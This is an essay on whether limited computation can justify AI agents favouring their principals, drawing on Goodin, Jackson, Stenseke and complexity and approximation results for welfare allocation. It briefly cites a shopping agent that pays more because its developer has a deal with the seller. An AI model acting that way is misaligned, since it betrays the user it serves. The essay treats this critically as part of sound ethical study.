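# Can computational limits justify partiality in AI agents?

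## The argument from limited attention, and why machines test it

Impartiality, in the sense most moral philosophers care about, means counting each person's welfare equally when deciding what to do. Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight or attention than equal concern for all would give them. Parents are partial to their children and lawyers to their clients, and few people think worse of them for it. Yet many well-known moral theories start from the premise that everyone is equally important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), the deepest issue between the two outlooks is whether impartial principles can ultimately justify all admirable partiality, or whether some of it is irreducible to them.

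One attempt to justify partiality on impartial grounds starts from the fact that nobody can keep track of everyone their acts affect, so more good comes about in total if each agent looks mainly after a few. Philosophers developed this argument with human beings and their institutions in mind. It applies less clearly to software, because a program can read forty medical files in the time a doctor takes to open one. But a program's computing power, its time and the amount of text it can take in at once are still finite.

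### An agent that books appointments

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, define an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective so as to change the state of its environment. The person or organization it acts for is its principal, a term from agency law. Between humans, agency law imposes a duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to act only for the principal's benefit within the relationship. For example, an agent sent to buy widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference.

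Riedl and Desai want software to meet a comparable standard. Their example is a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places a duty on the developers of AI assistants not to put their own interests, or those of third parties, ahead of the beneficiary's. Partiality towards the user is therefore already a serious proposal for how to build these systems, but a duty of loyalty gives no reason to think that such partiality is good for everybody else.

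Suppose a specialist clinic has twelve appointments left this month and forty people are waiting for one. Dana, whose knee is painful but stable, asks an AI agent to book her the earliest one. The agent watches the clinic's booking page and can take a slot within a second of its release. Some of the other thirty-nine patients are worse off than Dana. A few have agents of their own, and others are on hold on the phone. A partial agent books the earliest slot for Dana. Impartial optimization would instead mean choosing the plan with the best total outcome for all forty patients, which might well leave that slot to someone else.

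Riedl and Desai complain that computer science has neglected third parties, by which they mean the parties an agent does business with. In Dana's case that is the clinic, but the moral question is mostly about the other patients, who have no dealings with the agent.

### Special duties as shares of a general one

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, tries to explain why a state should owe its own citizens more than it owes foreigners. He develops a general account of special duties, the duties that particular people have to particular others, and calls them "distributed general duties". On this account, everyone has duties to everyone, and a special duty is one agent's assigned share of them.

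Suppose a swimmer is drowning while hundreds of people watch from the beach. None of them is related to the swimmer, or conspicuously closer or better at swimming than the rest. If they all plunge in, they will get in one another's way, and several people may drown instead of one. But if the beach has a lifeguard, the general duty of rescue becomes the lifeguard's special duty. According to Goodin, that responsibility comes from the appointment alone, even if the lifeguard was appointed for being a strong swimmer. The crowd should then keep clear unless the lifeguard is plainly and grossly incompetent.

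Similarly, hospital patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides their time equally among all the patients. Some doctors are better than others, but a patient is better off with any one of them than with a small share of everyone's time. Goodin makes the same argument for giving a defendant one lawyer rather than a different one at each court date.

Goodin gives three reasons why dividing the work should help. The first is specialization. The second is that some processes, such as an adversarial trial or the upbringing of a child, presuppose that each person has a champion. The third is "lumpiness in the information required to do a good job", together with people's limited capacity to process many cases at once. Information is lumpy when a small piece of it is worth much less than its share of the whole. For example, a doctor who has read a tenth of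 a patient's history may have missed an allergy, and so has less than a tenth of what good treatment needs.

Machines are a test of this informational reason. A trial would need opposing advocates even if every lawyer could remember every case in the country. But the doctor's one nth of attention is a problem only because attention is scarce and histories are long, so an agent that could absorb all n histories would have less need for the division. If the informational reason were the only reason for an agent to be partial, its partiality should shrink as its capacity grows.

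Because special duties on Goodin's account get all their moral force from general ones, general considerations can override them, at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances. The account also covers people who have been assigned to no one. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient off every doctor's list, that patient becomes the "residual responsibility" of all the staff physicians. Similarly, Goodin holds that the states of the world collectively owe refugees and stateless people a home, though no single state does. Until these people have a protector, it is wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly to their disadvantage. Universal special pleading serves everyone only if everyone has somebody to plead for them, so those who want to plead only for their own have a duty to see that the rest are covered. Goodin concludes that, in the actual world, giving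 priority to compatriots is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong.

This gives Dana's agent less support than the picture of doctors looking after their own patients suggests. The caller on hold has no agent. If the agent's permission to favour Dana comes from her place in a scheme that covers everybody, gaps in the scheme weaken that permission, however little the agent can compute. Differences between agents raise a related problem. Goodin holds that resources should be reallocated when some protectors have too few for the people they look after, and a patient whose agent checks the page only once an hour has little protection.

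### Sectors and scattering

Jackson (1991) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Consequentialism is the view that the value of an act's consequences determines whether the act is right, and the objection is that this view leaves no proper room for special concern for family and friends. Jackson replied that what people ought to do depends on the results they can expect, and that they can predict much better what will help a small, familiar group than what will help humanity at large.

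Jackson compares this with policing a crowd. The officers can each roam through the crowd, helping wherever help seems useful, or each can take a sector. Officers who stay in one sector learn who is there and where trouble is starting, and dividing up the ground leaves no part of it unwatched. Roaming looks impartial because no officer has favourites, but a commander can choose sectors without thinking that anyone in the crowd matters more than anyone else.

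Partial conduct on an impartial basis depends on a distinction that consequentialists have drawn since the nineteenth century, between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, cites Henry Sidgwick and John Austin for the point that the two can differ. Austin thought it absurd that lovers should kiss with the common good in view. Agents should decide on some other basis if doing so best promotes the good. An officer can think only about sector four all afternoon and still be carrying out the plan that is best for the whole stadium.

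Whether sectors are best is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from case to case. In *Consequentialisms*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003) counted Jackson's thesis about the "moral efficiency" of everyone looking after their own among the bold claims that a consequentialist might prefer to do without. The same post relays a case from Jamie Dreier in which a hundred parents stand on a beach and a hundred children are in the water. If every parent goes for their own child, 98 children survive. If every parent goes for the child most in danger, 99 do. Looking after one's own is the less efficient policy here, and the better one takes little calculation, because parents only have to see which child is in most danger.

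### The argument in steps

Put together, the rationale runs as follows.

1. The agent cannot find the act that is best for everyone its choice affects.
2. An agent is not obliged to do what it cannot do.
3. Among the policies the agent can follow, attending mainly to the people assigned to it does the most good overall.

So the agent should attend mainly to those people, and favour them.

Premise 2 is the principle that "ought implies can", and philosophers disagree about how much it excuses. Even if it excuses a great deal, premises 1 and 2 together only cancel one demanding obligation and leave open what should replace it. An agent that cannot find the best allocation could serve its principal, but it could also follow a queue, draw lots, or give way to whoever reports the worst symptoms. The last three options are impartial and take little computation. The argument therefore depends mostly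 on premise 3, which has to establish that partiality is better than these alternatives.

Premise 3 is also ambiguous, because it may concern a policy for all agents together or a policy for one agent, given what the others are doing. Goodin's hospital and Jackson's police squad are schemes that everybody follows. An agent that cannot change what the others do faces a different calculation. In the discussion beneath Weatherson's post, Matt Weiner suggested that if a parent takes the other rescuers' actions as fixed, the policy with the best consequences would be to save the child whom nobody else is saving. For Dana's agent, that would mean looking out for the patient who has no agent. A defender of premise 3 therefore needs the scheme to exist, or to be close enough to existing that acting as though it did brings it about.

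The conclusion also slides from attending to favouring. A doctor who studies only her own patients' files gives those patients more attention. But if she is in a corridor with one of her own patients and a colleague's patient, and the colleague's patient is in cardiac arrest, her limited attention gives her no reason to count that patient for less. Smith (2009), in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, isolates the point with a case in which Bloggs can give $100 either to his child or to a stranger. The stranger would benefit slightly more, and Bloggs believes this. He also believes that the consequences are otherwise the same, but he gives the money to his child.

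Most people would do the same. But Bloggs has only two people to consider and has already compared them, so he cannot defend his choice by appealing to limited attention. If he acts rightly, it must be for another reason, perhaps the value of the relationship itself. Dana's agent would be in the same position if the clinic's page showed one slot left and two people asking for it, with the other person in greater need.

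Bloggs could be defended on the grounds that it may be best overall for parents to have a settled disposition to favour their children, even though such a disposition will sometimes lead them to act wrongly. James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that partiality becomes part of a person and that nobody can take it up and drop it at will. Dreier suggested, in discussing the beach case, that people might ideally want parents who are disposed to put their own children first but who act against that disposition when following it would result in a death. Human beings may not be able to do this reliably. Designers might find it easier to build an agent that works for its principal by default and makes exceptions in cases it can recognize, although a trained disposition in software may not switch off cleanly either. To the extent that they can build one, this defence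 is weaker for machines than for Bloggs.

### Four different limits

Applied to Dana's agent, the argument is that the agent cannot work out the best allocation of twelve appointments among forty people, and so has no obligation to bring that allocation about. The argument's other claim is that, of the things the agent can do, getting Dana the earliest slot serves everyone best as a general policy for such agents. Whether the agent "cannot" work out the best allocation is now partly an engineering question, and the answer depends on what is stopping it. There are at least four possible obstacles, which discussions of human partiality tend not to distinguish.

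The agent may lack information. The other patients' records are private, and more processing would not let the agent work out from a booking page whose condition is getting worse. Jackson's argument relies most on this limit. How much the limit supports premise 1 depends on what "best" means. If the best act is the one that would turn out best, almost no agent can identify it, however powerful. Pettit instead ties rightness to the consequences that an agent can rationally expect. On that reading, ignorance changes which act is right and need not stop the agent from identifying it. Pettit adds that the better choice may be to find out more before deciding. Dana's agent, for example, could ask the clinic whether it ranks patients by urgency.

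Motivation is a separate matter, because an agent may know the best act and still be unable to bring itself to do it, as a parent might be unable to leave their own drowning child to save a stranger's. Griffin argues from "ought implies can" that acts outside the range of normal human motivation are not moral requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of objection, that impartial morality asks people to give up too much, from the objection that it demands more knowledge and reasoning than they are capable of. Dana's agent has no attachment like the parent's. If it reliably puts Dana first, someone trained or instructed it to, and it would be circular to excuse that disposition by citing the disposition itself.

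Insufficient computation is a different obstacle. An agent with all forty of the clinic's files, and so every relevant fact, would still have about 2.7 quintillion ways to assign twelve distinct appointments among the forty patients. That number alone does not make the problem hard. If each patient's benefit from each slot is known and the benefits simply add up, standard methods find the best allocation without listing the possibilities. But if one patient's benefit depends on who else receives what, there may be no known fast method. The agent could then have all the facts and still be unable to work out the best allocation in the time available.

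Narrow attention can constrain an agent even when the final calculation is easy. The agent might be able to assess any one file well, and to rank the patients once it had assessed them all, but have the capacity or money to read only five files properly before the slots are gone. It must then decide whose files to open, and whether to read five carefully or skim forty. Goodin's doctors are in this position, and lumpy information matters here because skimming may yield almost nothing.

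The question of whether computational limits can justify partiality in AI agents concerns these last two obstacles, too little computation and too narrow attention. An agent that books for Dana without considering other patients might do so because the clinic withheld their files, because its developer told it to ignore them, because the allocation problem was too hard, or because the files exceeded the amount of text it can take in. Its behaviour on the booking page would look the same in each case. One way to identify the cause is to supply the files, alter the instructions, allow more computing time, or increase the amount of text the agent can take in, making one change at a time, and see whether it begins to consider the other patients.

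## Which impartial welfare problems are intractable

The argument from limited attention assumes that an agent cannot find the act that is best for everyone its choice affects. Whether that is true depends largely on the problem, since some impartial problems stay easy with millions of people while others are hard in general with only two.

Suppose a charity has 30 items to give away among five people, and knows how much each person would benefit from each item. If the benefits add up, so that an item is worth the same to someone whatever else they receive, the charity can give each item to whoever gains most from it. This takes 150 lookups. With a million people it takes 30 million, or roughly a second on a laptop. This method counts everyone equally and finds the highest possible total benefit, so a large number of people is not enough to make impartial optimization hard.

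Items often interact, however. A stove is worth little to someone with no fuel, and a second stove adds almost nothing to the first. The charity then can't judge each item separately, and the obvious alternative is to compare complete allocations. Since each of the 30 items can go to any of five people, there are 5^30 allocations, or about 9.3 × 10^20. A computer checking a billion of them a second would take about 29,500 years.

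As with the clinic's appointments, the problem is hard only if there is no cleverer method than checking every possibility, however many there are. Computational complexity theory is the study of when that is so.

### Degrees of difficulty

Complexity theorists judge how demanding a method is by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. They count steps instead of seconds because a computer from the 1960s and a modern one go through the same number of steps when they run the same method (Stenseke, 2023, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*). Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. It is exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n. When n is 60, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes n^3 steps in about a fifth of a millisecond, but needs about 37 years for 2^n.

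Faster hardware barely helps when computing time grows exponentially with the number of items. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more items in the same 37 years. This matters for the defence of partiality because Goodin's informational reason for special duties should weaken as agents gain capacity, whereas an exponential limit would hardly change.

Theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise. The line is a rough one, since a method that took n^100 steps would count as fast. They also sort problems into classes:

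- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to find out whether the charity can reach a total benefit of 900, but if someone proposes an allocation that does, checking it only means adding up the benefits.
- A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.
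- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. All of NP lies inside it. The hardest problems in PSPACE are PSPACE-complete, and a proof that P equals NP would not by itself make them tractable.
- A problem is undecidable if no method always gives the right answer, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

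NP-hard problems are intractable only if P and NP are different. Most computer scientists believe they are, and Stenseke assumes it, but nobody has proved it. The 3SUM hypothesis, about finding three numbers that sum to zero, and the similar hypothesis about shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network concern only the exponent in the running time. Both problems can already be solved in polynomial time, so refuting either hypothesis would not show that NP-hard problems are tractable.

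These hardness results concern exact solutions in the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, no fast method finds the best answer to every instance. Some methods may still be fast on small instances or on most of the instances that come up, and others may quickly find answers that are provably close to the best.

### Sharing between two people

The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is by reduction, showing that a fast method for it would also solve some problem already known to be hard. A convenient choice for the known problem is subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target.

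Suppose volunteers' shifts of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 hours must be divided between two people who need help at home, and no shift can be split. Each hour of help adds one unit of benefit until a person has all the hours they can use. Ann can use 14 hours and Ben can use 17, for a total of 31, which is also the number of hours available. The total benefit reaches 31 only if no hour is wasted, so Ann's shifts must add up to exactly 14 hours. The five-hour and nine-hour shifts do. If Ann could use only 10 hours and Ben could use 21, no combination of shifts would add up to 10, and the highest possible total benefit would be 30.

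The same construction works for any list of numbers. Let the shifts add up to T hours, and let Ann's benefit be her hours up to a limit of t and Ben's be his hours up to a limit of T − t. Unless Ann receives exactly t hours, one of them receives hours beyond their limit, which add no benefit. The highest possible total benefit is therefore T if some of the shifts add up to exactly t, and less than T otherwise. A fast method for finding the best division of shifts could thus be used to solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and through that every problem in NP. Impartial allocation is therefore NP-hard even with only two people whose benefits follow very simple rules.

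This proof should not matter to an actual care service, because the problem is hard only when the numbers have very many digits. When shifts last a few hours each, a program can go through them one by one, keep a table of the totals they can add up to, and find the answer almost at once.

More people make the charity's problem harder, but by less than 5^30 suggests. Suppose the computer can look up what every bundle of the 30 items is worth to each person. With two people, it can try all of the roughly one billion ways to split the items in about a second. With five people, a method much faster than trying every allocation is to consider the people one at a time and record, for every set of items, the highest total value that the people considered so far could get from that set. The computer doesn't need to record which items each person received.

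Adding a person this way takes at most 3^30 steps, or about 2 × 10^14, because each item is assigned to the new person, assigned to the earlier people, or still unassigned. For five people, the whole calculation takes about a week at a billion steps a second, while comparing every allocation would have taken 29,500 years. A sixth person adds between two and three days, but ten more items multiply the work by about 59,000. In this version of the problem, the work grows exponentially with the number of items, not the number of people.

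### What people would have to report

The week-long calculation assumes that the computer already has a table of over a billion entries for each person, which somebody has to supply. *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2004) investigates how much people must communicate before anyone can identify the allocation with the greatest total value. Its focus is auctions, such as those for radio spectrum licences, where the value of a bundle is what a bidder would pay for it. Willingness to pay is a poor measure of welfare, since rich people can pay more for the same benefit. But the mathematics concerns numbers that add up across people, so it applies equally if those numbers measure welfare.

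Other researchers had designed auctions in which bidders describe only a few bundles per round, hoping to find the best allocation, or nearly the best, with much less communication. Nisan and Segal proved that in general this hope "is not justified". Any procedure that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it, at which each person would choose the bundle they have been given. One price per good is enough in a textbook market, but when indivisible items interact, every bundle may need its own price. Nisan and Segal write in the published version that this is true even when only two people divide L items, which form 2^L − 1 bundles.

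The result is a lower bound on communication, so it would hold even if the agent had unlimited computing power, P equaled NP, and everyone were honest. Nisan and Segal derive it by imagining an omniscient adviser who only has to prove that an allocation is best, while each person checks the proof against their own preferences. Even that proof can be exponentially long.

Accepting a less than optimal allocation does not always make the problem tractable. An easy policy is to give the whole collection to the person who values it most. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing a larger share of the possible value than this policy does still takes exponential communication. The average amount of communication is also exponential for some probability distributions over people's preferences, so the difficulty is not confined to a few rare cases. These distributions suit the proof, though, and people's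 actual preferences could require much less communication.

How much people must report depends on the kind of preferences they have. If the items are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes a person want less of another, one price per item is enough and communication is polynomial. In a somewhat larger class of preferences, where each item adds less value the more a person already has, exact optimization takes exponential communication. If all the items are identical, finding the exact optimum takes about as many numbers as there are items, but a small number of bits is enough to get arbitrarily close.

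Dana's clinic is in the easy class. Each patient needs one appointment, so twelve numbers, one for each slot, describe a patient's preferences, and 480 describe the preferences of all forty patients.

The communication problem disappears with a single principal, provided she knows what she wants. Dana can go through 30 items and say yes or no to each. She may find it hard to work out her favourite bundle, but she has all the information the choice depends on. When two people share the items, neither knows what the other would lose. To that extent, Nisan and Segal support premise 1 better than the reduction does, because the difficulty they identify arises only when there is a second person.

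The theorem supports the rest of the argument less strongly. It covers every procedure for reaching the best allocation, including one in which each person has an agent who bargains only for them. A society of partial agents therefore could not guarantee the best total with less communication than a single impartial agent would need. If partiality needs less communication, it is because partial agents accept a less certain result, and an impartial agent could do the same.

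### Plans and predictions

Stenseke surveys several welfare problems besides allocation that face a consequentialist agent. The survey begins with an agent that has no trouble predicting outcomes because it has an oracle, an imaginary device that determines in one step how good the outcome of any act or combination of acts would be.

With an oracle, choosing the best of n single acts takes n questions. Asking separately about several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, multiplies that by the number of values, which is still polynomial. Plans of up to two acts are also manageable. But when a plan may combine any number of the acts, and acts interact, there are 2^n − 1 plans to ask about. If the order of the acts also matters, the number grows in proportion to n!. Four possible acts give 15 unordered plans and 64 ordered ones. Ten give 1,023 and 9,864,100. Twenty give about 6.6 ×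 10^18 ordered plans, which would take about 210 years at a billion questions a second.

These counts assume that a plan's value may be unrelated to the values of similar plans. The agent then has to check every plan, because any plan it skips might be the best. Most consequences have more structure than this. For example, if Dana's agent emails the clinic and renews her library books, it can evaluate the two acts separately.

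An agent without an oracle has to work out what its acts will cause. Stenseke considers agents that do this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly affect the probability of others. One example is a trolley problem with eight variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, whether someone pulls a lever, and whether the trolley is heading for five people or one. An agent can use a network like this to calculate how likely the five are to be hit, given that it is a holiday. But for Bayesian networks in general, calculating such probabilities is NP-hard, even approximately.

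The difficulty of prediction depends largely on the shape of the network. If the variables form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of variables times the square of the number of values each can take. Probabilities close to zero also make prediction harder, and a fast approximate method exists for networks without them. A designer can therefore make prediction tractable by assuming a simple network, but Stenseke observes that the simple network may not match the world.

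Most agents also have to act repeatedly with only partial information. The standard model of this is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent doesn't know the true state of the world but receives an observation and a reward after each act, and tries to collect the most reward over time. For instance, an agent managing the clinic's waiting list might see which patients telephone but not which are getting worse. Finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Over an infinite future it is undecidable, so no program can always find the policy with the best consequences for the rest of time. This is a problem for the view that all the consequences of an act matter, however remote, but an agent that cared about only one person would face the same problem if that person lived forever.

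The restless bandit problem comes closest to the argument from limited attention. Its name refers to slot machines. A gambler chooses which machines to play, and the payouts of the others may change in the meantime. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children. A babysitter attending to a child learns where the child is and what mood it is in, while an unwatched child may be getting into mischief. The manager wants to assign the babysitters to minimize mischief.

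Finding the best policy for such a problem is PSPACE-hard, even when nothing in the problem is random. Deciding whether the best policy earns any reward at all is also PSPACE-hard. This rules out a fast method guaranteed to earn even a thousandth of the best reward, because checking whether that method earns anything would show whether the best policy does. Guarantees become possible if the limit on how many machines the gambler plays has to hold only on average.

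In the kindergarten, the extra difficulty does come from extra people, because one babysitter with one child has nothing to schedule. Assigning each babysitter to a single child for the whole day would make everyone's job simple, much as assigning each patient a doctor does in Goodin's hospital, but some children would have no babysitter. Visiting all the children in turn is about as simple and leaves no child out.

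Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible", assuming that P differs from NP. That is right if a perfect machine must find the exact best answer to every possible moral problem in a reasonable time. Few people would require this of a booking agent, and Stenseke accepts that intractability may be harmless when the input is small.

Stenseke also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which says that moral thinking and behaviour are subject to the limits of tractable computation. The thesis is partly a hypothesis for psychologists, who could use it to rule out theories of human moral thought that require intractable calculations. It is also a standard for moral theories. Insofar as a theory is meant to guide an agent, it should set only problems that are tractable with the agent's resources. These can include problems whose solving time grows exponentially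 with one part of the input, if that part stays small. For example, a clinic might have thousands of patients but only a handful of treatments that interact.

If the thesis is correct, an agent should not search through every allocation to maximize welfare or through every plan to find the best one for its principal. The thesis requires guidance that the agent can follow, but that guidance could be partial or impartial.

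### One principal or everyone

The size of most of Stenseke's problems depends on the number of acts, variables in a network, or possible states of the world, not on the number of people. The value of an outcome is a single number, which could represent the welfare of eight billion people or of one person. Finding out whether impartiality causes the difficulty requires comparing a version of the same task that counts one person with a version that counts everyone.

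| Task | Counting one person | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Give out items whose benefits add up | One pass | One pass |
| Give out items that interact, where more is never worse | Hand over everything | NP-hard with two people |
| Communicate enough to choose the best bundles | Name one bundle | Exponential in the number of items, with two people |
| Buy items on a fixed budget | NP-hard | NP-hard |
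| Find a sequence of acts that reaches a goal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Keep watch on restless children | Nothing to schedule | PSPACE-hard |

The budget problem is hard even when only one person benefits and the benefits add up. Suppose Dana's agent has a fixed sum to spend on equipment for her knee, and each product does her as many units of good as it costs in dollars. The agent can get the full benefit of the money only if some of the prices add up to exactly that sum, and deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem again. The agent cannot justify ignoring other patients by saying this problem is intractable, because it faces the same problem when it considers only Dana. As with the volunteers' shifts, the problem is easy in practice with ordinary prices.

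Planning is a more serious case. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) gives formal tests that a program can use to judge a plan. The deontological test passes a plan if none of its acts is bad in itself, whatever the results. The utilitarian test passes a plan if the agent could not have reached a better final state. The paper applies both tests to a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, in which case it will kill one. With the paper's numbers, pulling the lever leads to a state worth 4 and doing nothing leads to a state worth −4, so only pulling the lever passes the utilitarian test.

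The deontological test only requires reading through the plan, while the utilitarian test requires considering every plan the agent could have followed instead. In examples larger than the tram, there can be an enormous number of these. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues, in a later version of the work, found that the deontological test takes linear time (proportional to the length of the input) and the utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete.

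That difference comes from having to search through alternatives, which an agent must do even if it wants the best for only one person, rather than from utilitarianism's concern for everybody. Suppose that nothing has any value except Dana's having an appointment. Doing nothing then passes the utilitarian test only if no sequence of acts would get her one. Deciding whether some sequence of acts reaches a given goal is the basic problem of automated planning, and it is PSPACE-complete in general. Leaving the other thirty-nine patients out of the calculation therefore keeps the problem in the same complexity class.

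Some evidence supports the other side. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, compared how long it takes to evaluate acts by the standards of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and found hedonism the least complex. If hedonism here means considering only one's own pleasure, as the contrast with consequentialism suggests, then counting fewer people did make evaluation less complex.

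It is hard to know how much weight to put on this. Reynolds placed consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes, and Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that both need exponential time in the worst case on that analysis. The deontology result conflicts with the linear time that Lindner and colleagues found. Stenseke and Balkenius take the conflict as evidence that the computational complexity of ethics is poorly understood. The conflict probably arises partly because the analyses include different amounts of work under "deontology". Lindner and colleagues' test starts from a list that already gives the moral value of each act, so the linear time doesn't include the work of drawing up that list.

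Stenseke and Balkenius's own experiment shows that agents with the same moral aim can need very different amounts of resources. They simulated agents that repeatedly met ten situations without knowing at first how good each possible act was. One agent tried every act and from then on compared all the recorded results each time it had to choose. Another explored the same way but stored the best act for each situation as a rule. Both came to choose the best acts, but the agent with rules used a twentieth of the resources. Similarly, a clinic that has worked out a good impartial way to rank its patients does not have to work it out again for every appointment.

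The allocation problem is better evidence that other people can add difficulty. If Ann were the only person who needed help, and extra help never harmed her, the charity could give her every shift without calculating anything. Adding Ben makes the problem NP-hard. The hardness in that example depended on enormous numbers, but a small change to Dana's clinic produces a case where it does not.

Suppose that every patient needs a scan, a consultation and a physiotherapy session, and that each can manage only one particular combination of times. Dana's agent has to check whether Dana's three slots are free. If treatment would do every patient the same amount of good, an impartial agent has to find the largest group of patients whose combinations do not clash. This problem, called set packing, is NP-hard with three slots per patient, though there is a polynomial-time algorithm for two. The numbers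 involved are small and everyone's welfare counts the same, so the difficulty comes entirely from conflicts between patients' needs. At a billion groups a second, a computer could check every group that could be chosen from forty patients in about 18 minutes, and good methods would usually be far quicker. For a hospital network with thousands of patients, finding the exact best group might be impractical.

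*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault) makes the broader claim that coordinating people's preferences "quickly becomes intractable as the number of stakeholders grows". That holds for patients who need fixed combinations of appointments, but not for the charity, which can serve a million people in one pass because its items have separate benefits.

A defender of partiality who appeals to intractability therefore has to show that the agent's task is manageable when it counts only its principal's welfare but unmanageable when it counts the others' as well. If the task is intractable either way, the agent needs a shortcut whoever's welfare it counts, and its limits give it no reason to choose a partial one. In the original version of Dana's clinic, with one appointment per patient and the medical files available, the task is easy either way.

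## Approximate methods that still count everyone

An agent that cannot find the best allocation must use a worse one. If the aim is to do the most good overall, it should favour its principal only if this leads to a higher expected total than every impartial method it could use instead. A critic can therefore refute the argument for partiality in a particular case by finding one impartial method that the agent can run and that does better.

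### Giving each item to whoever gains most

Suppose a charity has a heater and a blanket to give to Ann and Ben. Ann would gain 10 units of benefit from the heater, 10 from the blanket, and only 11 from both, because either one makes her nearly warm enough. Ben would gain 9 from the heater, 2 from the blanket, and 11 from both. The charity can hand out the two items in four ways.

| Allocation | Ann | Ben | Total |
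|---|---|---|---|
| Both to Ann | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Both to Ben | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Heater to Ann, blanket to Ben | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Blanket to Ann, heater to Ben | 10 | 9 | 19 |

With 30 items and five people, the charity could not write out such a table. It could instead take the items one at a time and give each to the person who gains most from it, given what they already have. Computer scientists call this method greedy, because it takes the largest immediate gain and never revises an earlier choice. If the heater comes up first, Ann gets it, since she gains 10 and Ben would gain 9. The blanket would then add 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, so Ben gets it. The total is 12 instead of 19, because Ann got the heater when the blanket alone would have helped her just as much.

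Still, 12 is more than the 11 units from serving either person alone. The greedy method never does worse than giving everything to one person, provided that having more items never increases what another item adds for that person. Each item Ben received added at least as much for him as it would have for Ann at that moment, and it would add no more for her later, when she had more items. Moving all of Ben's items to Ann therefore cannot raise the total. The same reasoning applies with any number of people.

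In *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) proved that under this condition, called submodularity, the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible total. This is an approximation guarantee, a proof that a fast method always achieves at least a stated fraction of the best value.

The proof goes item by item. Suppose the greedy method gives the first item to someone who gains p from it. If the best allocation gave that item to somebody else, that person loses at most p, because nobody would have gained more than p from it. The person who received it may also gain less from the other items the best allocation gave them, again by at most p. The best total available from the remaining items is therefore at most 2p lower than the original best total, while the greedy method has already secured p. Since this is true at every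 step, the best total is never more than twice the greedy one. In the charity's case, p is 10 and the best use of the blanket afterwards adds 2, so the original best total of 19 is within the limit of 2 + 20.

Lehmann and colleagues give an example with two people in which the greedy method can achieve exactly half, so the guarantee for this method cannot be improved. But the proof works for any order of items, and some orders do better than others. One order they suggest starts with the item that has the widest gap between its largest and second-largest gains. For Ann and Ben, the gap is 1 for the heater and 8 for the blanket, so the blanket comes first and goes to Ann. The heater then goes to Ben, and the total is 19.

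For 30 items and five people, the greedy method needs 150 estimates of how much value an item would add to what a person already has. The exact method needed a week of computing and a table of over a billion entries from each person.

The greedy guarantee's advantage over serving one person also grows with the number of people. If the charity gives everything to whoever would benefit most from the whole collection, it achieves at least one nth of the best total for n people. With two people that is a half, the same as the greedy guarantee. But if forty people each need one of forty blankets, giving all the blankets to one person achieves a fortieth of the best total, whereas the greedy method gives everyone a blanket. An agent that works for Dana has no guarantee, because it doesn't look for the person who would benefit most, and if Dana already has a blanket, forty more may help nobody.

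### How close a fast method can get

*Optimal approximation for the submodular welfare problem in the value oracle model* (Vondrák, 2008) raised the guarantee from a half to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Its method tracks the probability that each person will receive each item, and raises these probabilities in small steps. At each step it estimates, for each item, who would gain most on average from a slightly better chance of receiving it, and raises that person's probability. When the probabilities for every item add up to one, it uses them to assign all the items at random. The guarantee applies to the average total over such draws.

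The "value oracle model" in the title means that the method can query only what a given bundle is worth to a given person. According to *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (2011), no method that makes a polynomial number of these queries can guarantee a larger share, whether or not P equals NP.

The improvement takes a lot of computation. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem under Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a conservative upper limit on the number of questions: the product of the number of people and the number of items, raised to the eighth power. For five people and 30 items, this is about 2.6 × 10^17 questions, or eight years at a billion questions a second. The exact method would be faster at this size, even though its running time grows exponentially. With 40 items, the upper limit is 81 years, and the exact method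 takes more than a thousand years. An agent with a few seconds to decide would do better to use the ordinary greedy method.

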